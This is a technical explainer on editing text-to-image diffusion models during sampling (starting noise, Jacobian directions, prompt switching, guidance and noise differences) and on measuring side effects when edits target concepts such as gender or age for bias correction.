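# Editing a diffusion model's inputs and noise predictions during sampling, and checking which concept changed

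## How a diffusion model samples an image and where the process can be edited

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. It starts from a field of random numbers, predicts which part is noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats until a picture remains. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion work this way, with a written prompt steering the predictions. Because the picture forms over tens or hundreds of steps, a user can change the result without changing the network's weights, by choosing different starting noise, rewording the prompt, or altering the network's output before the next step uses it. A common reason to do this is to reduce social bias. If a model draws most doctors as men, for example, an edit during sampling can push some of them toward "woman". It is harder to establish whether the edit changes only gender, and the sampling equations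 help explain why.

### The noise prediction and the score

Training begins with clean images and spoils them. In the scheme that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, one takes a clean image x_0, draws Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The result x_t is the noisy image at step t, and ᾱ_t is the share of signal variance left in it. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, over which ᾱ_t falls from 0.9999 to about 0.00004, so that x_1000 is noise for all practical purposes. Sampling runs the other way, from step 1,000 down to 0. "Early in sampling" therefore means a high t and an ᾱ_t near zero. (Several later papers write α_t for the same quantity.)

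The network, ε_θ, receives x_t and t and estimates the ε that went into the mixture. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over images, noise draws and steps. The estimate cannot be exact, because many clean images, each with its own noise, could have produced the same x_t. Yun (2025), in *An explicit formulation of the learned noise predictor*, gives a short proof that the prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of ε over all clean images compatible with x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. When x_t is still almost pure noise, the prediction corresponds to a blend of very many possible images.

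From this follows the link to the score, the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the image:

ε_θ(x_t, t) = −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log q(x_t)

Here q is the density of noisy images at step t. For a single known clean image, the gradient of the log density is −ε/√(1 − ᾱ_t), and averaging over the clean images compatible with x_t gives the equation above. Removing predicted noise therefore moves x_t toward more probable images. The equation holds exactly only for the ideal predictor. A trained network approximates that predictor, and Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function.

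### One deterministic step

The original sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh noise at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also supports samplers that add less, or none. The version with none goes by the initials of their title, DDIM, and most of the editing literature starts from it. One step reads:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

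P_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

D_t = √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The symbols P_t and D_t come from *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023). Each sampling step first predicts the clean image, P_t, by solving the noising formula for x_0 with the network's noise estimate in place of the true noise. It then uses D_t, the direction back towards x_t, to add predicted noise at the slightly lower level of step t−1.

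P_t and D_t both contain the noise prediction ε_θ, with a minus sign in P_t and a plus sign in D_t, so altering ε_θ changes the two terms in opposite directions. Kwon and colleagues conclude that these changes nearly cancel. *SEGA* (2023), which steers images by altering ε_θ, disputes this conclusion.

The size of an edit's effect also depends on its timing. Adding δ to the noise prediction changes P_t, the guess of the finished picture, by −√((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) · δ. The factor multiplying δ is about 10 when ᾱ_t is 0.01, 1 when ᾱ_t is 0.5, and about 0.1 when ᾱ_t is 0.99. The same δ therefore moves the guess about a hundred times as far near the start of sampling as near the end, although more steps remain to revise an early guess. Kwon and colleagues edit only the early part of sampling, reasoning that the high-level content forms there and the later steps fill in details too fine to notice.

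DDIM adds no fresh noise during sampling, so the starting noise, the prompt and the settings completely determine the image. The basic way to examine an edit is therefore a same-seed pair, which compares two images made from the same starting noise, one with the edit and one without. Any difference between them comes from the edit. With a sampler that adds noise, both runs must also use the same noise at each step. The differences can still be large, and *SEGA* notes that minor rewording of a prompt often produces an entirely different picture.

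### The network's inputs and the places to intervene

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and similar models, the noise predictor is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through successive layers into small feature maps with many channels, then expands it. Its inputs are the noisy image, the prompt embedding and the step number.

The noisy image is usually a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than a grid of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder to compress pictures into this smaller grid of numbers and ran the whole diffusion process on it. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass. The equations above still hold, with the latent in place of x.

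A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). In Stable Diffusion, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), this encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and has about 123 million parameters, compared with the U-Net's 860 million. The vectors enter the U-Net through cross-attention layers at several resolutions. Each layer computes a query for every image location, compares it with a key computed from every token, and gives that location a weighted mix of the tokens' values, so a word like "glasses" can influence some regions more than others. The U-Net also receives the step number as an embedding, because it uses the same weights at every step and has to handle every level of noise.

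An edit can enter a step before, inside or after this network:

| Place | What one changes | How the change reaches x_{t−1} |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The starting noise x_T, the noisy image x_t or the prompt embedding | The U-Net computes a new noise prediction from the changed input; a changed x_t also enters P_t directly |
| Bottleneck features | The activations h_t of the deepest layer, which become h_t + Δh_t | The remaining layers turn the changed features into a new noise prediction |
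| Noise prediction | The output ε_θ, which becomes ε_θ + Δε_t | The change goes straight into P_t and D_t |

Kwon and colleagues call the bottleneck activations h-space. Their sampler uses the altered prediction only in P_t and keeps the original in D_t, which avoids the cancellation they describe.

Each step's output, x_{t−1}, is the input to the next step. An edit therefore affects the network's predictions at every later step, wherever it was made and even after the user stops editing. This feedback causes much of the difficulty in determining what an edit did.

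### Classifier-free guidance

Most people who have used a text-to-image model have already edited its noise predictions, usually through a slider. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, needs a network that can predict noise both with and without a prompt. To get one, they blanked the conditioning on a random fraction of the training examples; blanking 10 or 20 per cent worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse. At sampling time the network runs twice on the same x_t, and the sampler combines the results:

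ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, p) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

Here p is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. The sampling step uses the combined prediction ε̃ in place of ε_θ. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the sampler uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the sampler extrapolates past the prompted prediction, in the direction away from the unprompted one. The term in brackets is a noise difference, which for ideal predictors would be a rescaled gradient of the log probability that the prompt fits the image.

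Sources define the scale differently. Ho and Salimans write (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, p) − w · ε_θ(x_t, ∅), which is the same formula with s = 1 + w, so w = 0 in their tables is the plain prompted model. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) and *SEGA* both use s. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) uses a parameter λ, and setting λ = 0 removes the prompt's effect entirely.

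Raising the guidance scale makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Ho and Salimans measured this on models that draw a requested class of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, making 50,000 images per setting. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception Score (IS) rises when a classifier recognises the images confidently. For 128 × 128 images and 256 sampling steps, the unguided model had an FID of 7.27 and an IS of 82. The FID reached its best value, 2.43, at w = 0.3. At w = 4, the IS rose to 421 but the FID worsened to 21.53, meaning that individual images were easier to recognise but the set as a whole resembled the real photographs much less.

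Two observations in the same paper apply to edits generally. Strongly guided images had saturated colours, even though the label named only an object. Ho and Salimans also caution that lost diversity may do harm where some part of the data is already underrepresented. They did not count demographic groups, so the paper does not show this harm in pictures of people, though it is plausible. For example, if most training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, stronger guidance toward "doctor" could increase the share of men in the output.

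### Concepts, side effects and social bias

In the caution about underrepresented groups, the user asked for "doctor" and gender came with it. A concept is a property of an image that a person could name in a caption, such as glasses, age or a watercolour style. A stricter, probabilistic definition is possible, but this one is enough for describing pictures. The target concept is the one an edit is meant to change, and a side effect is a change in any other concept.

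Social bias in an image generator is a systematic skew in the shares of genders, ages, races or other groups among the people it draws, or in the traits it gives those groups. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that a diffusion model of celebrity portraits produces roughly three men for every seven women. For Stable Diffusion, prompted with four occupations, they report an average gender Fairness Discrepancy of 0.564. This is the Euclidean distance between the generated shares of the groups and a reference distribution, usually equal shares. A single split of about 90 to 10 would give the same number. Choosing the reference requires a judgement about what the pictures ought to look like, and the measure doesn't capture traits. A generator could draw equal numbers of male and female doctors and still make all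 the women young. Because correcting one bias can introduce another stereotype in this way, side effects are part of the problem of correcting bias.

### An edit labelled "woman"

Suppose the unedited image shows a male doctor of about fifty with short grey hair, and the image generated from the same seed with an edit labelled "woman" shows a woman of about thirty with long brown hair. Comparing the two images is enough to show that the target changed and that age and hair changed too. The comparison doesn't settle whether one can tell which concept the edit acts on from the edit itself, which is a vector added to a noise prediction or to the bottleneck features. The label "woman" is weak evidence about that, because it only names the prompt or training label used to derive the vector.

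Measurements on real edits look much like the imagined pair. *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere* (2024) describes a method for diffusion models that learns edits from pairs of images, and scores the results with CLIP. Its gender edit moved the gender score by 94.7 percentage points, but also lowered the score for beards by 19.8 points and for smiles by 4.3. This is a clean edit by the standards of the field. Losing a beard could reasonably count as part of the target, so the size of the side effect depends on how one defines "gender". The change in smiles is harder to justify that way. The table covers only gender, beards, smiles and whether a face looks Asian, so it can't show whether the edit also changed age or hair length. The paper also warns that biases in CLIP and Stable Diffusion can tie age to white hair or eyeglasses. Such biases can affect the scores as well as the edits, because a scoring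 model that associates two concepts may register a change in both when only one has changed.

Researchers had already seen this pattern in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of generator that makes an image in one pass, and called it entanglement. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) gives the example of an edit meant to make a face older that also adds glasses, and traces entanglement to biological relations between attributes and biases in the training data. Correcting for it can work for one pair of concepts and fail for another. In the experiments of *GANalyzer* (2023), a corrected edit toward "man" no longer made faces angrier but still made them older.

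The younger face in the imagined pair has at least two possible explanations. The added vector may contain youth and long hair along with gender, because the prompt "woman" carries all of them. Or the vector may shift gender alone, and the network may add youth and long hair over the remaining sampling steps, which cannot happen in a one-pass generator. After the edit, x_{t−1} looks slightly more like a woman, and the next noise prediction averages over the clean images compatible with it. If the women in the training data are mostly young and long-haired, that average leans toward youth and long hair, and so does the one after it. Both explanations predict the same finished pair, but they call for different repairs. Removing the age component from the vector helps only in the first case, while the second requires a further edit to hold age in place.

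Reading the edit directly requires a way to match numbers to concepts. For features inside the network, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations h as a few active features out of many. Shi and colleagues' version encodes h as a much longer vector s = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. It then decodes s as ĥ = W_dec s + b, and is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖². A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers hope that each feature in s will respond to just one thing that a person can name.

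Even with such features, the label "gender" can cover several different attributes. Shi and colleagues selected the features that most affected a gender classifier's output, then looked at how each one changed the images. They named some of these features "short hair", "mustache" and "side pose". The "side pose" feature was related to age as well as gender, since it often appeared in images of older men.

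## Changing the inputs: starting noise, noisy image and prompt

A user can edit the inputs by supplying different starting noise, adding a vector to the noisy image partway through sampling, or changing the prompt. The effect of changing the prompt is much easier to predict, because a prompt describes the intended result in words such as "old", while starting noise and added vectors are numbers with no description attached.

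### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number a user gives to the random number generator to produce x_T, the starting noise. With DDIM and a fixed prompt, the seed determines the image, although nobody could tell which image by looking at the random numbers. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how each x_T instead leads to a distribution of possible images when the sampler adds fresh noise.

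Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the learned features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear in the image. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used detection and segmentation models to outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if the region where it was active matched the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

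Tinaz and colleagues then took 5,000 new prompts and read the features during the first sampling step, when the network's input is still the starting noise. Outlines predicted from the bottleneck features matched the objects in the finished images with a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable at that step. The match is rough, since two rectangles of equal size score 0.26 when they share about 41 per cent of their area, and some of the overlap could come from regularities common to most pictures, such as a main object near the centre. But they could also read a coarse layout, less accurately, from features computed with the empty prompt. At the first step those features depend only on the starting noise and the step number, which suggests that the noise itself determines part of the layout.

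If so, some seeds should suit a given prompt better than others, and *Golden RPG* (2026) reports that several studies have observed this. The simplest way to use this is to generate images from many seeds and discard the unsuitable ones. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* to prepare the prompt-switching experiment described below. They needed starting noise that does not already lead to the concept under test, so they used a vision-language model to check each unedited image and dropped the seeds where the concept was present. When they checked 1,000 seeds with the prompt "a realistic photo of a landscape", they found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 over-represents some things the prompt did not request, such as mountains. When too few seeds remained, they also used the concept as a negative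 prompt, which makes guidance push away from it. The same kind of selection could balance a set of portraits by gender without altering any individual image.

*Golden Noise for Diffusion Models* (2024) refines the starting noise with NPNet, a small network that takes random noise and the prompt and returns a slightly corrected version of the noise. Its training data was filtered with HPSv2, a model that scores images by how much people are likely to prefer them. The paper claims significant gains for little extra time. But because the filter rewards preferred images, the correction doesn't target a single concept, and a better score wouldn't show what had changed in the picture. *Golden RPG*, which builds on NPNet, also points out that the prompt enters the network as a single vector that modulates every position of the noise identically, so NPNet can't treat "red apple on the left" differently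 from "blue cup on the right".

### Directions in the noisy image

Adding an arbitrary vector to x_t mostly damages the image. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) tried random vectors on a face model and on Stable Diffusion and got degraded images with no meaningful edit. They instead looked for the directions in x_t that affect the U-Net most strongly.

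They begin with a photograph and run DDIM backwards over 100 steps to find starting noise that would regenerate it, a procedure called DDIM inversion. Then they denoise forwards again and stop at some step t. Here the first half of the U-Net maps x_t to the bottleneck features h_t, and the Jacobian of that map is

J = ∂h_t / ∂x_t

Each column of J lists how all the bottleneck features respond to a tiny change in one value of x_t. A small displacement v changes the features by Jv. The first direction, v_1, is the unit vector that makes the squared size of this response as large as possible:

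‖J v‖² = vᵀ Jᵀ J v

The second, v_2, has the largest response among vectors perpendicular to v_1, and so on. These are the right singular vectors of J, which satisfy J v_i = σ_i u_i, where u_i is the direction in which the features move and σ_i is how far they move. Park and colleagues call ‖Jv‖ a pullback metric because it measures distance between noisy images by how much their bottleneck features differ. They preferred this to distance in x_t itself because x_t is noisy and Kwon and colleagues had found that straight-line moves in h-space edit images sensibly.

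A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so J is too large to compute in full. The power method instead starts from random vectors and repeatedly applies J and its transpose to them, keeping them perpendicular to one another, until they converge. Finding 50 directions took three to four minutes on one consumer graphics card, and finding three took ten seconds.

Simply adding a multiple of v to x_t sometimes produced noisy images. The edit therefore takes a detour through the noise prediction:

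x̃_t = x_t + γ · [ε_θ(x_t + v, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

The edit happens at only one step, with its strength set by the factor γ, and ordinary DDIM steps complete the image. Park and colleagues say they don't understand why the detour improves quality, and they note that the same v can mean something slightly different with and without the detour.

The procedure uses singular values to rank directions by the size of the response, without reference to any concept. A person then has to look at the edited images and decide that one direction is "age" and another "facial expression". All the names in the paper come from this kind of inspection. A singular vector may not correspond to one concept, because the method makes the directions perpendicular and the concepts people have words for need not be. In one of the paper's tests, projecting a random vector onto the space spanned by the discovered directions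 also gave a clean edit, a change of pose. So the space as a whole seems to contain meaningful changes, and the method selects particular axes within it by the size of the response.

The names also don't carry over reliably from one image to another. J depends on x_t, so every photograph has its own list of directions, and someone who wants to turn straight hair curly in ten photographs would have to find the right direction ten times. Park and colleagues tried to transfer a direction by converting it to its feature direction u, projecting that onto the other image's feature directions, and converting the result back into a change of x_t. The transferred edits kept their meaning at t = T, the start of sampling, but often lost it at t = 0.6T. This fits measurements on 15 samples, whose spaces of feature directions were most similar at the start and became less similar as sampling went on.

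The step also affects which properties change. Edits at T altered coarse properties such as age and species, while edits at 0.6T altered nose colour or expression. This happened even though the paper's settings for the models without prompts make γ eight times as large at 0.6T as at T. In Stable Diffusion, edits at T were unstable and often caused drastic, unexpected changes, so the examples for that model use 0.7T and 0.6T.

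The paper reports a side effect that bears on social bias, in which a direction named "beard" turned a woman into a man. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which few women have beards. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't establish whether the vector itself or the later sampling steps caused the change.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, kept the idea of a Jacobian but changed the output. Their method, LOCO Edit, differentiates the predicted clean image P_t with respect to x_t. Because P_t is itself an image, one can ask for directions that change a chosen region, and the method does not depend on the network having a U-Net's bottleneck. From the formula for P_t in the previous section, the new Jacobian is

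J_P = ∂P_t / ∂x_t = (I − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∂ε_θ/∂x_t) / √ᾱ_t

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the network counts a displacement v entirely as noise. Its noise prediction then moves by v/√(1 − ᾱ_t), the two terms cancel, and the predicted clean image stays where it was. A direction can thus have a large effect on the noise prediction and none on the picture. This may be why a variant that ranked directions by ∂ε_θ/∂x_t did poorly in the comparison reported below.

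Chen and colleagues found that J_P has low rank over much of sampling. With time running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), fewer than a tenth of the possible directions accounted for about 98 per cent of the sum of squared singular values between t = 0.7 and t = 0.2. For a model of 32 × 32 colour images, that means fewer than about 307 directions out of 3,072. They also found that the map from x_t to P_t is close to linear at t = 0.7, so doubling a change to x_t roughly doubles the resulting change in P_t. They prove versions of both properties for an ideal predictor, assuming that images come from a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians. Real networks only partly match the theorem, which predicts low rank throughout sampling, because their measured rank is high near both ends.

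An edit then runs as follows. The user marks a region, say the eyes. The method inverts the photograph to a step between t = 0.7 and t = 0.5, computes the Jacobian of P_t inside the region and takes v from its top five right singular vectors. This v can still disturb the rest of the picture, so the method also finds the five directions that most affect everything outside the region, collects them as the columns of a matrix V_out, and subtracts their share:

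v_p = (I − V_out V_outᵀ) v

Finally it adds a multiple of v_p to x_t, once, and lets DDIM finish.

Human evaluators judged whether each edit changed the target and left unrelated regions alone. LOCO Edit succeeded in 80 per cent of cases. Blended Diffusion, which uses CLIP to edit inside a mask, succeeded in 55 per cent, the bottleneck method of Kwon and colleagues in 47 per cent, the ∂ε_θ/∂x_t variant in 37 per cent and the method of Park and colleagues in 32 per cent. When the evaluators judged directions transferred to other images, LOCO Edit succeeded in 91 per cent of cases and Park and colleagues' method in 14 per cent. These tests were run by LOCO Edit's inventors, and they favour local edits, which the bottleneck methods were not designed to make. Blended Diffusion scored better than LOCO Edit on similarity to the original image, partly because it sometimes changed nothing.

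The subtraction protects regions of the picture but not concepts. If the mask covers a whole face, nothing in the formula stops v_p from changing age, gender and expression together. A tight mask over the mouth narrows the possibilities, but someone still has to look at the result to tell whether the direction corresponds to "smile" or "lipstick". More recent work refines the geometry. For example, *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses a pre-trained model to build another distance measure for noisy images.

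Chen and colleagues also added a version for text-to-image models that takes an editing prompt, because some changes, such as adding glasses or altering curly hair, were hard to find among the unlabelled directions. It computes the predicted clean image with the original prompt and again with the editing prompt added, and takes the difference d. The direction v = J_Pᵀ d, with the Jacobian taken under the editing prompt, is the gradient that shows how to change x_t so that P_t moves towards d. The masking and subtraction steps are the same as before. The editing prompt labels the direction from the start, but the direction represents whatever the model adds to a picture when the prompt includes "with glasses".

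Park and colleagues saw something similar in Stable Diffusion, where the prompt influences J. When they computed the directions under the prompt "lion", all the leading ones made the animal more lion-like. The prompt influenced the directions less as sampling went on, and below about 0.7T the directions found under different prompts began to converge.

### Switching the prompt partway

The prompt is the only input a person can read. One can start sampling with a neutral prompt and change it partway through. Sammani and colleagues turned this into a measurement method called Prompt-Conditioned Intervention (PCI).

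Sampling starts with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person". At step t, the prompt changes to "a realistic photo of an old person" for the remaining steps. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-3B, then answers a yes-or-no question about whether the person in the finished image is old. Repeating this over 100 seeds gives the share of images in which the concept appears, which the paper calls Concept Insertion Success. Measuring this share for every possible switching step gives a curve of Concept Insertion Success against t.

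The horizontal axis is τ = t/1000, which runs from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. Switching at τ = 1 is the same as using the concept prompt throughout. The curve falls as the switch comes later, because near τ = 0 too few steps remain for the new word to have any effect. To compare curves, Sammani and colleagues record τ_50 and τ_70, the smallest values of τ at which insertion still succeeds in 50 and 70 per cent of images. A higher value means the switch must happen earlier.

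The experiments covered about 800 combinations of concept and context, including age groups, genders, ethnicities, animals, clothing, actions, colours, weather and artistic styles. They used five models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use U-Nets, while PixArt-alpha is a diffusion model built on a transformer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, a related family trained to move from noise to image along a nearly straight path.

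Properties of the whole scene (style, time of day, weather, season and colour) had the earliest deadlines. Gender and age group came in the middle. Accessories had the latest deadlines among human properties. In SDXL, τ_50 for accessories was 0.41, so in a 40-step run the switch could come as late as about step 24 and still produce the hat or glasses half the time. For a 70 per cent chance, it had to come by about step 19. The rectified-flow models generally had earlier deadlines and steeper curves. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, τ_50 was 0.53 for accessories and 0.69 for physical traits.

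The deadlines also depend strongly on context, which these averages don't show. SDXL could insert a baby later into a playground than into a bus stop, while the opposite was true for a teenager. It could add medical scrubs later in a hospital than in the street. More generally, a concept has to be added earlier when the combination is unusual, as in the paper's examples of a female football player and a male cashier. Correcting a stereotype means asking for the less usual combination, so a deadline measured on the neutral prompt "a person" would probably be too late.

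Removing a concept is harder than adding one. When sampling began with the concept prompt and switched back to the base prompt, removal tended to fail much earlier in the process than adding did. One reason the paper gives is that the early steps have already committed the model to the concept. It may also matter that the base prompt doesn't exclude the concept, since "a person" still correctly describes an old person. Sammani and colleagues regard the deletion curves as less stable and don't use them as a main measure.

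The insertion curves look fairly robust. Four vision-language models gave closely matching curves for six animals, and rewording the prompts shifted the values slightly without changing the curves' shape. A trial with 1,000 seeds indicated that 100 were enough. But combining concepts can change how late they can be inserted. "Female" and "Asian" behaved together much as they did alone, but when the prompt asked for a female person in a sketch, both attributes could be inserted later than either could separately.

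The same curves can guide editing: one picks a success rate, finds the corresponding step and switches there. To test this, Sammani and colleagues used 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each and compared the results with those of two existing editors, NTI+P2P (which works through attention maps) and Stable Flow. They used CLIP to compute three scores, for which higher is better. "Preservation" measures how similar the edited image is to the unedited one, "fit to prompt" measures how well the edited image matches the concept prompt, and "direction" measures how well the change in the image agrees with the change in the wording.

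| Method | Preservation | Fit to prompt | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| PCI at τ_30 | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| PCI at τ_50 | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| PCI at τ_60 | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| PCI at τ_70 | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| PCI at τ_90 | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

PCI beats both rivals on every measure only at τ_50, although Sammani and colleagues report the result without that limit. At τ_60 and above, NTI+P2P preserves more of the original, and at τ_30 it fits the prompt better. The table clearly shows that an earlier switch inserts the concept more firmly but also changes more of everything else. Sammani and colleagues recommend the range from τ_50 to τ_70.

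### Layout first, style later

A prompt switch remains in force until sampling ends, so it can't show which steps caused the change. Tinaz and colleagues intervened in each stage separately, though they edited features inside the network rather than its inputs. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of sampling, then added or subtracted the learned concept vectors in the bottleneck during the corresponding stage (t from 1.0 to 0.6, from 0.6 to 0.2, and from 0.2 to 0).

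Their layout test tried to confine an object, such as a bee or a book, to one quarter of the picture. They strengthened the object's features in that quarter, suppressed them elsewhere, and used a segmentation model to locate the object's centre in the finished image. By chance, the centre would fall in the chosen quarter 25 per cent of the time. In the style test, they added a "cartoon", "sea and sand" or "painting" feature across the whole image, on 1,000 prompts, and counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all. They also recorded LPIPS, which measures the perceptual difference between the images before and after the edit, with 0 meaning identical.

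| Stage of the edit | Object in the right quarter | Style similarity rose | Average rise | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits could move objects, but early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, which explains the large LPIPS value. In the middle stage, the layout had largely settled. An attempt to place a book in a new corner could turn a teacup there into a book and leave the original book where it was. Style edits worked well in this stage. In the final stage, neither kind of edit changed much. The 78 per cent success rate for late style edits is misleading because it counts any rise in similarity as a success, and the visible changes were minor differences in texture.

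Layout predictions support the same conclusion. Their accuracy improved from the first step to the middle of sampling and then levelled off, although errors in the reference outlines may partly explain the plateau.

In the layout comparison, Tinaz and colleagues needed a very large intervention to move objects early on. They list strengths of 4,000 for the early stage, 400 for the middle and 1,000 for the final one, so some of the difference between 80 and 35 per cent could come from strength rather than timing. The style test used nearly equal strengths (8, 10 and 10), so its comparison is easier to trust, at least for three styles in one model.

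In PCI, style is one of the first concepts that a prompt switch can no longer change, whereas Tinaz and colleagues edit it best in the middle stage. Part of the explanation is that a prompt switched early stays in effect through the middle stage, so its success doesn't show that the early steps create the style. PCI also needs a vision-language model to agree that the finished image has the requested style, such as a sketch, whereas Tinaz and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder study needed only a small rise in CLIP similarity. Finally, pushing a "cartoon" feature directly into the bottleneck may work at steps where the word "cartoon" in the prompt no longer has much influence, so how late a concept can be changed may depend on the kind of edit.

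### Choosing the step, and knowing what one has chosen

For most purposes, the best step to start an edit is the latest one at which the target still changes reliably, because later edits preserve more of the original picture. Layout edits have to start near the beginning. Edits to gender and age can wait until around the middle, and edits to glasses can usually wait longer. *SEGA* applies the same logic with a warm-up setting that delays an edit until after the first steps.

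An exact timing measured on one model may not hold for another. All these studies express time as a fraction of sampling, but models use different noise schedules, so the same fraction can correspond to different values of ᾱ_t. It is safer to measure the curve for the concept in the intended context, but a single SDXL curve with 100 seeds and 40 switching steps requires 4,000 images. Testing fewer steps would give a usable approximation.

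A late edit also isn't guaranteed to avoid side effects. The PCI table measures preservation by the similarity of whole images, which might drop very little if a portrait keeps its background, pose and clothing while the face changes in both age and ethnicity. But a late edit leaves the network fewer steps in which to add the traits that usually accompany the new concept, so it may reduce side effects that come from that feedback. None of the experiments above distinguishes between these two possibilities.

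Starting noise has no readable labels. Even NPNet's correction, which depends on the prompt, has no description of what it changes. The Jacobian directions of Park and colleagues can be named only after someone has looked at the images. LOCO Edit's mask specifies in advance where the change should appear, but not what it will be. Prompt switches and the text-guided version of LOCO Edit have a label from the start, but it describes only what the user asked for. In the PCI experiments on "old person", the vision-language model was asked only whether the person looked old, so an image in which a young woman had become an old man would have counted as a success.

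## Changing the predicted noise with extra prompts

A prompt switch uses a new prompt for the remaining steps. Another method is to keep the original prompt, run the network again on the same noisy image with an extra prompt such as "glasses", and add part of the result to the noise prediction. Classifier-free guidance already does this with a single prompt. With several prompts, almost any written description can be used as an edit, without training.

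### Adding noise differences

Image generators often drop items from a long description. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, split such a description into short prompts c_1, …, c_n and added up their noise differences:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + Σ w_i · (ε(c_i) − ε(∅))

Here ε(c) is short for ε_θ(x_t, c), the noise prediction with prompt c, and w_i sets the strength of each prompt. With one prompt, this is ordinary guidance. Liu and colleagues call the operation AND. Their NOT operation steers towards a wanted prompt c and away from an unwanted prompt c̃:

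ε̂ = ε(∅) + w · (ε(c) − ε(c̃))

It needs the wanted prompt because the opposite of "dark" could be a bright picture or random noise.

The formula for AND rests on an assumption about probabilities. If the prompts are conditionally independent given the image, then

p(x | c_1, …, c_n) ∝ p(x) · Π p(c_i | x)

Independence means that someone who already has the image learns nothing more about whether "long hair" fits from being told that "woman" fits. This is reasonable for a finished picture, where both are visible, but much less so for the noisy images on which the sampler uses the formula at almost every step. A noisy image could still become many different people, so knowing that "woman" fits makes long hair more likely.

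Liu and colleagues measured how well AND works on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. They trained a model to place one object at a requested position, then combined requests and used a classifier to check 5,000 images per setting. The model satisfied every request in 86.4 per cent of images when given one request, 59.2 per cent when given two and 31.4 per cent when given three. If each request succeeded independently at the single-object rate, the figures for two and three would be about 75 and 65 per cent, so the requests interfere with each other. The best competing method, an energy-based model, reached 7.3 per cent with three objects.

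Some failures put a property in the wrong place. A prompt for a bear in a red forest produced a red bear, for example.

### What a noise difference contains

A noise difference has a precise meaning when the predictors are ideal. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x_t) = p(x_t | c) · p(c) / p(x_t)

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x_t removes p(c), which does not depend on the image:

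∇ log p(c | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | c) − ∇ log p(x_t)

Both terms on the right are scores, and an ideal noise prediction is −√(1 − ᾱ_t) times the score. Therefore

∇ log p(c | x_t) = −(ε(c) − ε(∅)) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

*All but One* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from models, gives the same equation with σ_t in place of the square root. The minus sign is there because the sampler subtracts noise, so adding the noise difference to the prediction moves the image in the direction that makes the prompt more probable. Together, the two noise predictions act as an implicit classifier, without anyone having trained one. With a real network the relation is only approximate, and *SEGA* acknowledges that it offers no guarantee.

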